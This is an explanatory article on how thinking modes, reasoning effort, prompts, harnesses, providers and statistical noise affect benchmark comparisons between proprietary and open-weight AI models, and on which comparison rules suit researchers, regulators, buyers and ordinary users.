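# Thinking Modes, Prompts and Harnesses: Comparing Proprietary and Open-Weight AI Models Fairly

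## What a benchmark score measures, and the settings behind it

Developers, governments and buyers compare AI language models mainly through benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Many current models have a thinking mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This generally raises scores on hard problems, so a test in which only one model uses it is hard to defend. An evaluator can turn thinking on for both models, but that may not be enough to make a comparison between a proprietary model and an open-weight one fair.

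The answer depends partly on what people want the comparison to show and partly on the settings used to produce the score. Thinking is one of a dozen or more such settings, and companies other than the evaluator choose some of them.

### Models, thinking, prompts and harnesses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a token that marks the end of the response or the text reaches a length limit.

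A model's parameters, or weights, are a very large collection of numbers that hold what it learned in training. If a model is open-weight, anyone with the hardware can download its weights and run it. A proprietary model is available only through its developer's products or through licensed services such as Amazon's cloud, which offers Anthropic's Claude models. Evaluators usually reach both kinds through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The provider is the organization that runs the model and answers those requests. For an open-weight model, the provider may have no connection to the developer.

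In a thinking mode, the model writes text for its own use before it writes the answer. *Thinking*, from Anthropic's Claude documentation, describes the model restating the problem, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. This thinking consists of ordinary generated tokens, which the model draws on when it produces the answer. The tokens cost money and take up room in the context window. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, a model may use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them on a problem. "Thinking on" can therefore mean very different amounts of thinking, and many providers offer a reasoning effort setting that raises or lowers the amount.

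The prompt is the text the model receives. It often includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the question. A model that has to act as well as answer also needs a harness, which is software that supplies tools, manages the model's context (the text it can read at a given moment) and decides when to stop. Many sources call this a "scaffold". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls it the agent harness, to distinguish it from the evaluation harness, which runs the whole test and records and grades the results. The article also points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating a harness and a model working together.

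### One question, from file to score

GPQA Diamond is a widely used benchmark of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so guessing gives a score of about 25%. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), the benchmark includes a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts who tried it did not.

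For each of these questions, the benchmark's file holds the question, the four options and the correct choice. The evaluator's software inserts the question and options into a template, whose wording is the first setting. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, compared the GPQA Diamond templates in four public code libraries and found four different wordings. One includes an instruction to think step by step before answering, while another includes an instruction to give only the letter. The libraries also differ in their system prompts and in their default temperatures, which are 0, 0.5 and 1. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0 the software always takes the most likely token.

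Next the software sends a request. Besides the prompt, the request can include a thinking setting, an effort level and a cap on output tokens. Leaving an option out is still a choice, because the provider fills in a default. *Adaptive thinking*, a page in Amazon's AWS documentation, warns customers that a request with no thinking option runs without thinking on Claude Sonnet 4.6 but with thinking on Claude Sonnet 5.

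The request may go straight to a provider or pass through an aggregator, a service that forwards requests to many providers. An aggregator saves work, but it adds a layer of software where a setting can be dropped. The provider then runs the model with its own hardware, software and limits. If thinking uses up the whole output cap, the response ends before any visible answer, and the grading program receives a blank answer.

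Even grading multiple-choice answers requires decisions by the evaluator. A program has to find the letter the model chose, typically by searching for a pattern such as "Answer: B", so a model that picks the right option but reports it in another form is marked wrong. Epoch AI lists three older models that averaged between 13% and 15% on GPQA Diamond, well below guessing, because they did not follow the required format. The evaluator also has to decide whether to retry requests that fail outright or count them as wrong, and how many times to run the full set. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and averages the results.

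### One agent task, from repository to score

SWE-bench Verified measures how well a model fixes problems in real software. In each task, the model receives a problem report, called an issue, from a popular Python project on the code-hosting site GitHub, and has to change the project's code to fix the problem.

The evaluation software first builds an environment, usually a container, which is an isolated workspace that holds the project's files and the programs needed to run them. The harness then sends the model a prompt that describes the issue and lists the available tools, such as tools for reading files and running commands. The model replies with a request to use a tool. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back for the model's next reply.

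This loop can run for many turns. The text grows with each one, and because a model can read only a limited amount at once, the harness may have to shorten or drop earlier material. The loop ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the run reaches a limit on turns, tokens, time or money. The project's tests then determine the grade, regardless of how the model described its work. The attempt passes only if the tests that used to fail now pass and the change has broken none of the others.

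Nearly every setting from the multiple-choice question also applies to the agent task, on every turn. The agent task adds the choice of tools, the rules for trimming the context, the stopping limits and the state of the container. It also adds a rule about attempts. Scores are higher when a task counts as solved if any of several tries succeeds than when only one try is allowed.

If a harness changes the thinking setting between a tool call and the return of its result, Anthropic's API disables thinking for that request without returning an error. An evaluator could therefore launch a run with thinking on and record it that way, even though some turns ran without it.

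### Elicitation, confounds and noise

Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to get a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can give the model tools, place it in a harness, generate several answers and keep the best, have several copies criticise one another, or prompt the model to break a task into parts. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A poorly elicited model can therefore look much weaker than it is.

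*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes elicitation as aiming for whatever level of performance the evaluator set out to measure, which may be the model's performance in ordinary use rather than its upper limit. The guide comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union.

Trouble starts when elicitation differs between the models under comparison. Suppose a proprietary model runs in a harness that its developer has tuned for months, while an open-weight model runs in a generic harness with a tight output cap. The proprietary model comes out eight points ahead. Some of those points may belong to the model and some to the harness or the cap, and the two scores alone cannot settle how many. This is an elicitation confound: a difference in elicitation that could be mistaken for a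 difference between models. As a rough sum:

observed gap = difference between the models + difference in elicitation + random noise

It is rough because the same setting can help one model more than another. Turning thinking on for both models removes one item from the middle term. The usual remedy for the others is matched elicitation, which means choosing every model's settings by the same stated rule.

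The last term behaves differently because chance enters the choice of tokens, so the same model can answer the same question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. Some variation remains even at temperature 0, partly because of how providers batch requests. *evalci* (2026), a paper that introduces a statistics library for evaluations, reports that the scores from two runs of a single model sometimes differ by more than the published scores of two rival models.

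Random noise pushes a benchmark score up about as often as down, so its effect shrinks over many runs, but a confound pushes the score the same way every time. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which warns that prompt format and task environment can introduce "random or systematic variations". Repeating the test doesn't remove the systematic ones. For example, if a length cap cuts off a model's answers, running the model 16 times makes the score more precise but doesn't correct for the cap.

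### How much noise to expect

Noise has the advantage that an evaluator can calculate its size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers might have asked. The score is then an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the standard error of that estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is

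standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n is the number of questions.

If a model scores 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198), or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 90% plus or minus roughly 4 points.

The gap between two models' scores is less certain than either score. If a second model gets 86%, its standard error is about 2.5 points. For two independent results, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, here about 3.3 points. The four-point lead therefore has a margin of error of about 6.4 points either way, so the data are compatible with no difference. When both models answer the same questions, Miller recommends a more precise method, taking the difference question by question.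 The same questions tend to be hard for different models, and this method cancels out that shared difficulty. If the two sets of marks had a correlation of 0.5, the margin in this example would fall to about 4.5 points, which is still larger than the lead.

Running the benchmark repeatedly averages out the model's own inconsistency, but doesn't reduce the error that comes from which 198 questions the benchmark happens to contain. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering a question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of further answers can cut it by more than two-thirds. An analyst who pooled 16 runs and treated them as 3,168 separate questions would get a standard error of about half a point, which is far too small.

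### What outsiders can see and control

Proprietary and open-weight models differ in ways that no setting removes. The AI Security Institute notes that once a developer has released a model's weights, people can copy them, share them and run them on private systems. Dozens of services may offer a model under the same name, each deciding for itself how to run it. One may quantise the weights, which means storing each number less precisely to save memory. Another may shorten the text that the model can read, or use an outdated template for laying out the conversation. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says that different providers may serve the same model "with materially different capabilities", and Epoch AI considers the provider the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models.

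Someone has to choose how to serve an open-weight model before anyone can score it. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* reports that the US agency has looked for companies to host such models for its evaluations. Evaluators can use the developer's own service, where there is one, as a reference, but they may not want to send it secret test questions. Evaluators who run the model themselves gain control but risk misconfiguring it. They can look for such mistakes, though, because they have the weights on disk, can read every token of the reasoning, and can repeat the test years later on the same file.

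The developer of a proprietary model, or a cloud company it has licensed, handles the configuration. This spares the evaluator many errors but hides most of what happens. Anthropic never returns Claude's raw reasoning; at most, the customer gets a summary written by a different model. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning, but reports how many tokens it took. An outsider normally cannot check whether every request is routed to the same model in the same configuration. It is just as hard to detect whether the service adds its own instructions, or drafts several answers and returns one. Some proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5.2, do not let the customer switch thinking off.

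A low score for an open-weight model may come from a fault in how the model was served, which a careful evaluator could find and fix. With a proprietary model, the benchmark measures the whole service, and only the company that runs it can work out how much of a high score the model would earn alone.

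## Deciding what a fair comparison should show

Matched elicitation requires a single stated rule but does not specify which one. Several rules are defensible, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about the same two models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to mark every model's answers in the same way. It adds that how strictly they should standardise prompts and settings "depends on the goals of the evaluation".

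Evaluators can choose from four main rules: give the models the same nominal settings, run each model at its best, give the models equal resources, or test each model as users normally get it.

### Same nominal settings

One rule for a fair comparison is to give every model the same value for every setting that shares a name, including the prompt, the temperature, the thinking switch, the effort label and the output cap. This suits a researcher who wants to know the effect of one change, such as a new prompt, and so has to keep everything else constant. The rule is also easy to state and for others to repeat.

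Settings with the same name can do different things, and "default" is the clearest example. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, sorts models by what they do when the evaluator sends no thinking option. On a task that calls for a one-word reply, some models produce a handful of tokens, while others reason first and produce hundreds or thousands.

A list of shared settings can also leave out an important setting that differed. In *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026), four models rated Japanese companies' reporting, all at temperature 0 and with a cap of 16,000 output tokens. The researchers ran GPT-5.5 at full reasoning effort but left the other three at their defaults, saying that those providers offered no comparable setting. That suited a study of what heavy reasoning adds, but anyone who saw only the shared settings would think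 the four models had run under the same conditions.

An evaluator can define each label as a fixed number of tokens, so that models are compared at the same amount of reasoning instead of the same label. The harness in *ReasonLab* (2026), a test of prompting techniques, sets "low", "medium" and "high" to 1,024, 8,192 and 24,576 reasoning tokens, with another 4,096 for the answer. This doesn't work with every service. Where a service had no separate channel for reasoning, the reasoning and the answer had to share the 4,096 tokens.

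### Each model at its best

Here the evaluator searches for the settings that give each model its highest score, puts equal effort into each search, and reports the results on tasks not used in the searches. The models may end up with quite different prompts, budgets and tools.

A regulator assessing risk needs this rule because someone planning a cyberattack won't stop at the default effort level. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for companies whose most advanced models fall under the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adjusting computing power, harnesses and tools, or by fine-tuning the model (training it further). They must at least match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model.

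A fair comparison doesn't always need the largest compute budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out that results with a lot of compute show what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results with little compute show what everyone else could.

The objection to comparing models at their best is that nobody can prove a search has found a model's best performance, and the score partly reflects the evaluator's skill. The AI Security Institute calls elicitation part science and part craft, and warns that current methods often transfer poorly from one model to another. A team with years of practice on one company's models will probably get more out of them than out of an unfamiliar open-weight model, even if it spends equal hours on both. McFadyen and colleagues gave all the models in their main experiment the same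 harness and a few simple techniques, and they describe the results as a lower bound on what such methods can elicit.

The options available to the search also differ between the two kinds of model. Anyone with the hardware can fine-tune an open-weight model, but outsiders can fine-tune a proprietary one only if its developer allows it.

### Equal resources

The evaluator limits how much of one resource (tokens, money or time) each model can use on a task, and chooses the other settings freely within that limit.

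This rule is mainly for buyers. A company with a million documents to process wants to know which model will get more of them right for the same money, and someone waiting at a screen cares about time. Comparing models at equal token counts matters most to researchers who study how efficiently models reason. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, good evaluation practice can inform decisions about which AI to buy. A score reported without the cost of achieving it gives a buyer little help.

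A problem with the rule is that the choice of resource can decide which model wins, and no resource is neutral. Developers split text into tokens differently, so the same paragraph can take more tokens in one model than in another, and a token from a large model usually takes more computation than one from a small model. Prices include profit margins, and for an open-weight model they vary between providers. Time depends on the hardware and on how busy the service is. With any resource, testing at a single limit shows only one point on the curve of score against the amount used.

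A token limit can also be hard to set because some proprietary APIs either do not publish an exact maximum or change it dynamically, according to *Idea First, Code Later* (2026), which tested 19 models on competitive programming.

### Each model as users normally get it

Under this rule, the evaluator names a group of users and runs each model through the product that group uses, with its default settings. The group has to be specific because a programmer who pays for an API and a student who uses a free chat app may get very different behaviour from a model with the same name.

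Ordinary users need this rule, and so does anyone who advises the public. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026), a study of health chatbots, warns that independent testers may otherwise measure "the model available to auditors" instead of the product that patients use.

The difference can be large enough to change how products rank. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to the chat websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and to the closest matching APIs. Across seven products and nine benchmarks, scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower on the website (90.8% to 93.9%). Many of the ranking changes were between products with similar scores, and the researchers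 could not confirm that the website and the API used the same model.

They also tried to make the API behave like the website. For five of the products, they added publicly circulated versions of the hidden system prompts, and the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. In a smaller test, changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning didn't reliably close the gap either. So to find out what users get, an evaluator generally has to test the product itself, which is slow and may break the provider's terms of service.

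The deeper objection is that "normally" may have no definite meaning. A proprietary chatbot has one official website, but companies often update their models without announcing it, and *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes even a named model as "a moving target" for this reason. An open-weight model may have no usual form. Some people use the developer's app, others use one of many hosting services, and others run a compressed copy on a laptop.

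### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. An open-weight model and a proprietary model take the same benchmark, and their scores have no random noise.

- With thinking off, the open-weight model scores 50 and the proprietary model 60.
- At maximum effort, the open-weight model scores 78 using 80,000 tokens per task, and the proprietary model scores 76 using 30,000.
- With both held to 30,000 tokens, the open-weight model scores 70 and the proprietary model 76.
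- The open-weight model's tokens cost a quarter as much.

| Rule | Open-weight | Proprietary | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same nominal settings: thinking off | 50 | 60 | Proprietary |
| Same nominal settings: maximum effort | 78 | 76 | Open-weight |
| Each model at its best | 78 | 76 | Open-weight |
| Equal tokens (30,000) | 70 | 76 | Proprietary |
| Equal money (the price of 30,000 proprietary tokens) | 78 | 76 | Open-weight |
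| Equal time, if both write at the same speed | 70 | 76 | Proprietary |
| As users normally get it | depends on the product | depends on the product | Undecided |

An evaluator can follow the rule of same nominal settings by switching thinking off for both models or by setting it to maximum for both, but a different model wins in each case. This is a ranking reversal, a change of settings that changes which of two models scores higher.

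Treating the maximum-effort scores as each model's best assumes that neither model can score higher, but a better prompt or harness could easily overturn a two-point lead.

In a comparison at equal cost, a budget for 30,000 proprietary tokens buys 120,000 open-weight tokens. The open-weight model needs only 80,000 of these, or two-thirds of the budget, to reach its full score of 78. A smaller budget, for 7,500 proprietary tokens, buys 30,000 open-weight tokens, enough for the open-weight model to score 70. The example doesn't include the proprietary model's score at 7,500 tokens, but it is presumably between 60 and 76, so either model could score higher.

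If time is the limit, speed also matters. The open-weight model would have to generate tokens about 2.7 times as fast to produce 80,000 in the time the other model takes to produce 30,000.

The performance users get depends on each product's thinking settings, which can't be determined from the scores. If both products leave thinking off, the proprietary model scores higher, 60 to 50. If the open-weight model's host runs it at maximum effort while the proprietary model's free app leaves thinking off, the open-weight model scores higher, 78 to 60.

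Real models can differ in token use by even more than this. *OckBench* (2025) measures both accuracy and token use. On this benchmark, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash at its maximum setting got 82.5% right using 83,600 tokens, while GPT-5.4 at its medium setting got 82.0% right using 3,200.

### Comparing models or whole systems

People usually attribute a score to a model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) starts from a definition used by the OECD, in which a model is "a core component of an AI system", and points out that this doesn't settle which parts of the system belong to the model.

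It helps to sort benchmark comparisons by what someone wants to claim. Comparing systems shows which complete package did better as configured. A comparison of models is meant to show which set of weights would still do better if the rest of the package changed, for example if both models moved from their developers' own products to one standard harness. The rule about what users normally get is about systems by definition. A researcher who wants to know whether one training method beats another needs to compare models.

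Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026), in *IB2*, define the system under test by eight parts:

- the model and its version
- the provider and the route to it
- the numerical precision of the weights
- the reasoning effort
- the limits on text, images and tool calls
- the tools
- the required output format
- the harness

By their definition, changing only the provider makes a different system. They ran one open-weight model on 128 office tasks, once through each of two providers, and it scored 26.12 with the first and 62.25 with the second. They later found that the first provider rejected any request with more than four images, although the benchmark's requests could contain thirteen.

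An evaluator of a proprietary model cannot control the provider's route, precision and limits all at once. Stenstrom and colleagues conclude that the model cannot be scored on its own, and that open-weight and proprietary models can be compared only as systems. They add that a "model" score for open weights is the score of one reference configuration.

As a point about measurement this seems right, but evaluators can still learn something about the models. They can vary the parts they do control and see whether the ranking holds. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this with nearly 30,000 attempts at agent tasks, involving 54 models, 13 harnesses and nine benchmarks. They calculated how far each benchmark's ranking could be trusted, using a ratio between 0 and 1:

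reliability = signal / (signal + noise)

Signal is the variation in performance that the claim is about, and noise is other variation that could change the order. If a harness suits one model especially well, that advantage is signal for a buyer choosing a complete system, who will benefit from it, but noise for a researcher ranking models. Depending on the benchmark, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking systems and between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. A leaderboard can therefore rank systems reliably without reliably ranking the models inside them. The figures for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses.

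Even this study had to decide what counts as part of a model. Hardy and colleagues count GPT-5 at high effort and GPT-5 at minimal effort as two models, so they treat the reasoning setting as part of the model but the harness as separate.

Any claim about the model inside a proprietary service is an inference that assumes the service's hidden parts add little or nothing. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can test how much such parts add by changing them one at a time.

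### The argument for turning thinking on

Suppose someone says that a comparison is fair because both models had thinking enabled. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Thinking is the main setting that differs between the two models.
2. Turning on the same switch gives both models the same treatment.
3. The other settings affect both models alike.
4. The resulting score is what the reader wants to know.

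If any of the four fails, the comparison may still be fair, but the thinking switch is no longer enough to show it.

An evaluator can't call thinking the main difference without knowing how large the other differences are. Thinking is easy to notice because providers advertise it, while few readers see an output cap or a faulty template. Even if thinking has the largest single effect, several smaller effects can add up to more. For example, if thinking is worth ten points, four other settings that each favour one model by three points are worth twelve together.

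Turning on the same thinking switch in two models doesn't ensure that they think for the same amount, because developers decide separately what their switches do. If the question is what each model can do at its best, an evaluator can reasonably leave that difference alone, since a model's habit of thinking at length is part of the model. But this reasoning fails for a buyer who pays for every token, because longer thinking costs more.

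The premise about the other settings depends on how their effects combine. Write a model's score under a particular group of settings as

score = model's ability + general effect of the settings + special effect of the settings on this model

When two models run under the same settings, subtracting one score from the other removes the general effect, which is the same for both, but leaves any difference between their special effects. Turning thinking on can create a special effect. In the invented example, a cap of 30,000 tokens lowers the open-weight model's score by eight points at maximum effort and doesn't change the proprietary model's. With thinking off, the same cap would probably have changed neither score.

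The last premise holds only if all readers have the same question. With both models at maximum effort, the open-weight model wins by 78 to 76, which is useful to a regulator who wants to know what each can do. That result would mislead someone whose apps for both models leave thinking off, because the proprietary model would give them better answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to decide what an evaluation is for before they design it. An evaluator who does so may find that the right comparison has thinking off for both models, or on for only one, because that is how people use them.

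## Setting the thinking mode and reasoning effort

After deciding what a comparison should show, an evaluator has to choose how much each model may think. Most current models offer some control over this, but the controls work differently and have different defaults.

### How models learn to think at length

*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) traces thinking modes back to a 2022 finding that models did better at arithmetic and other reasoning when they wrote out intermediate steps. Users of early language models had to ask for these steps, but by the end of 2024 OpenAI had trained its o1 models to write them unprompted.

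The main training method is reinforcement learning. The model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program marks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the kind of text that led to right answers more likely. On hard problems, the model tends to do better when it tries several approaches and checks the result, so it learns to write at length.

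A thinking mode may also include more than one long chain of text. ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, a 2025 article from a group that runs reasoning benchmarks, describes systems that recombine pieces of reasoning, or run several chains in parallel and take a vote. People outside the labs can't be sure which systems do this.

Rewarding only right answers gives a model little reason to stop early, so developers often add a charge for length. In simplified form, each attempt earns

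reward = (1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong) − price per token × tokens used

Suppose a model is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer, minus a small penalty for each token of thinking. If another 10,000 tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 85%, the expected gain is 0.05, so the extra thinking increases the total reward only if the penalty is below 0.000005 per token. A developer can train one model with several penalties and give each a label, such as "low effort" or "high effort", which then works as an effort setting.

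*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the different ways several open-weight models got their settings. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling in roughly the way just described, with an effort value that can vary continuously. Kimi K3's training penalised attempts that went over a token budget for each problem. DeepSeek trained specialist models with different length penalties and then trained V4 to imitate them. With Qwen3, the software interrupts the reasoning when the token budget runs out.

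Settings with the same name come from different mechanisms. Training of this kind rewards a model for its average performance over many problems, so, as Sun and colleagues point out, it doesn't guarantee that a higher setting will do better on any particular question.

### The controls an evaluator may meet

Some developers publish thinking and non-thinking versions as separate models, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3. Choosing between them changes the weights as well as the thinking. An on/off switch keeps the weights the same, but the model may still think a little when the switch is off. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, still does some reasoning at its "minimal" setting.

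Effort levels are now the most common control. They usually have names, though DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a number that goes up to at least 100. The named levels differ between models. In tests by Sun and colleagues, DeepSeek V4 Flash had "low" and "high" but no "medium", and the lowest thinking level for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, was "high".

In principle, a token cap limits thinking directly. In 2025, ARC Prize found that Claude models kept fairly well to their thinking budgets, but Gemini models followed theirs only very loosely. On the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $0.804 per task with a budget of 1,000 thinking tokens and $0.813 with no stated budget, so the budget can't have limited its thinking much.

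With adaptive thinking, the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long, and the effort level only influences that decision. Moon (2026), in *The Price of Thinking*, ran Claude Sonnet 5 this way on AIME 2026, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. When Moon didn't set an effort level, 140 of 150 responses included some thinking. On one problem, all five responses were wrong, and each cost less than a tenth of a cent, so they can have included little or no thinking. When Moon explicitly set effort to high on that problem, the most expensive response cost about 600 times as much as the cheapest.

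### The same switch, 80 times the tokens

Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five models 100 moral dilemmas, including variants of the trolley problem. Each model answered with thinking off, or at its lowest setting, and again with thinking on, using the same weights. Madur aimed for light thinking in every case, but each provider offered a different control.

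| Model | Type | Setting for "thinking" | Average reasoning tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Proprietary | Cap of 1,024 tokens | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | Proprietary | Medium effort | 84 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | Low thinking level | 532 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open-weight | Switch on | 912 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open-weight | Switch on | 2,639 |

Qwen3.5 used 80 times as many reasoning tokens as Claude, which used about 3% of its cap. The settings can't explain all of the difference in a simple way, since GPT-5.5 at medium effort used far fewer tokens than Gemini at low effort.

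Turning thinking on changed Qwen3.5's verdict on 9% of the dilemmas and DeepSeek's on 8%, compared with 1% for Claude and Gemini. Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek also did the most thinking, and Madur warns that comparisons between models mix up the effect of thinking with its amount. The larger changes therefore may not mean that thinking affects the judgment of open-weight models more.

The exact ratio is a poor guide to other work, because these questions were short and Claude thinks for much longer than 33 tokens on hard problems. The counts may also measure slightly different things. Nous Research's 2025 study *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that many services reported reasoning tokens unreliably, and that Claude's count covered only a summary of its reasoning. Madur describes the 2026 counts as the tokens that providers billed.

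Effort labels can change meaning even within one company. On the older benchmark ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize paid $200 per task for OpenAI's o3-preview at "low" and $0.50 for the later o3 at "high". The preview had a separate setting for drawing multiple samples, which the effort label didn't reflect.

### Defaults

Leaving every model at its default creates a new difference, because several open-weight models default to their highest reasoning effort while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models default to medium. Moon checked the proprietary models' defaults in July 2026, using the documentation and test requests. Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3* lists that model's default, and Manohararajah and Thangarasa report the default for Kimi K3.

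| Model | Type | If the request leaves the settings out | Can thinking be off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | Proprietary | Medium effort | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | High effort, thinking always on | No |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Proprietary | High effort, thinking off | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Proprietary | High effort, adaptive thinking | Yes |
| GLM-5.3 | Open-weight | Max effort | No |
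| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | Max effort | No |

Anthropic's API has separate settings for effort and thinking, so the entry for Opus 4.8 is not contradictory, though it looks that way. A record of "high effort" for that model doesn't show that thinking was on.

Requesting the same named effort level from every model can also produce mismatched settings without raising an error. According to the *GLM-5.3* model card, the self-hosted model accepts low, high and max, and treats any other value as max. A request for "medium" would therefore run GPT-5.6 at its middle setting and self-hosted GLM-5.3 at full effort.

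Even two requests that should be equivalent may behave a little differently. Claude Sonnet 5 defaults to high effort, so requesting high effort explicitly should change nothing. In Moon's test, the explicit requests cost about 15% more on average than the default ones. They scored 92.7% and the default ones 91.3%, which is too close to count as a difference. Moon always queued the explicit request before the matching default one, so the timing might explain the extra cost.

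### How far thinking moves scores

The most useful recent evidence on this question comes from Sun and colleagues, who ran four proprietary and four open-weight models at several effort levels, keeping the tasks, prompts and harness fixed for each model on each benchmark. Most of the researchers work at Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models and hosted the ones in the study.

These are their scores on GPQA Diamond, the science benchmark described earlier, averaged over four attempts per question. A dash means the model doesn't have that level.

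| Model | Type | None | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | Proprietary | 82.4 | 91.0 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | Proprietary | 72.6 | 86.1 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | Proprietary | 64.0 | 81.8 | 88.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Proprietary | 81.8 | 78.8 | 88.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 66.7 | – | 89.4 |
| Inkling | Open-weight | 67.4 | 65.3 | 84.3 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | – | 84.2 | 91.5 |
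| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Open-weight | 73.4 | 89.8 | 89.9 |

Going from no thinking to high effort added 7 to 25 points. Among the seven models that can run both ways, the proprietary models led the open-weight ones by an average of 6 points with thinking off and about 2 points at high effort. Those averages depend heavily on which models were in the study. The gap also narrowed partly because a model that starts at 82% on the benchmark has less room to improve than one that starts at 66%.

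The effect can be much larger in mathematics. GPT-5.6-terra got 7.3% on AIME 2026 without thinking and 89.7% at low effort.

Changing the effort setting can reverse a ranking. With thinking off, Claude Sonnet 5 beat DeepSeek V4 Flash on GPQA Diamond by 81.8 to 73.4. At low effort, DeepSeek won by 89.8 to 78.8, and at high effort they were about level. On AIME, Claude led by 79.7 to 65.0 with thinking off, DeepSeek led by 96.3 to 72.3 at low effort, and the two were within a point of each other at high effort. Both models had the same effort label in each comparison, yet an evaluator who ran only one comparison could report a clear win for either model or a tie.

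Sun and colleagues ran the open-weight models up to "max" effort but stopped at "xhigh" for the proprietary ones, whose max setting was too expensive. This is not a problem for studying how each model responds to effort, but it would add another confound to a comparison of the models' top scores.

On agent tasks, higher effort can buy a few points for a lot of tokens. Z.ai has a private benchmark for coding agents, Z.ai Code Bench, and *GLM-5.3* gives these results for the company's own models:

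- GLM-5.3 solved 31.4% of tasks at high effort, with about 50,000 output tokens per task.
- At max effort it solved 34.5%, with about 75,000.
- The older GLM-5.2 solved 23.4% at max effort, with about 96,000.

GLM-5.3 scored 3.1 points higher when it used 50% more tokens. Claude Fable 5 reached 39.5% at max effort. GLM-5.3's developer ran these tests on its own private benchmark, so the results are weak evidence about rival models, but they are better evidence about how the two GLM-5.3 settings compare.

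DeepSeek's published figures, as Manohararajah and Thangarasa report them, show a larger gain relative to the extra tokens used. Raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increased its average on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3% and used roughly 2.5 times as many output tokens.

*CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests agents as coworkers in an organization, reports the largest gains from higher effort among late-2026 models. Going from low to the highest effort raised Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate by 26.3 points and GPT-6.2 Astra's by 13.5. At higher effort, models used up to 57 times as many reasoning tokens per run and took up to 3.8 times as many turns. The models whose use of reasoning tokens grew most also had the largest gains in pass rate.

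Higher effort can also widen the gap between open-weight and proprietary models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu et al., 2026) tested how well models work in a team. Going from default to high effort raised the scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points, but lowered the score of the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro by 3.7. As a result, the lead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon over Kimi grew from 16.7 points to 26.

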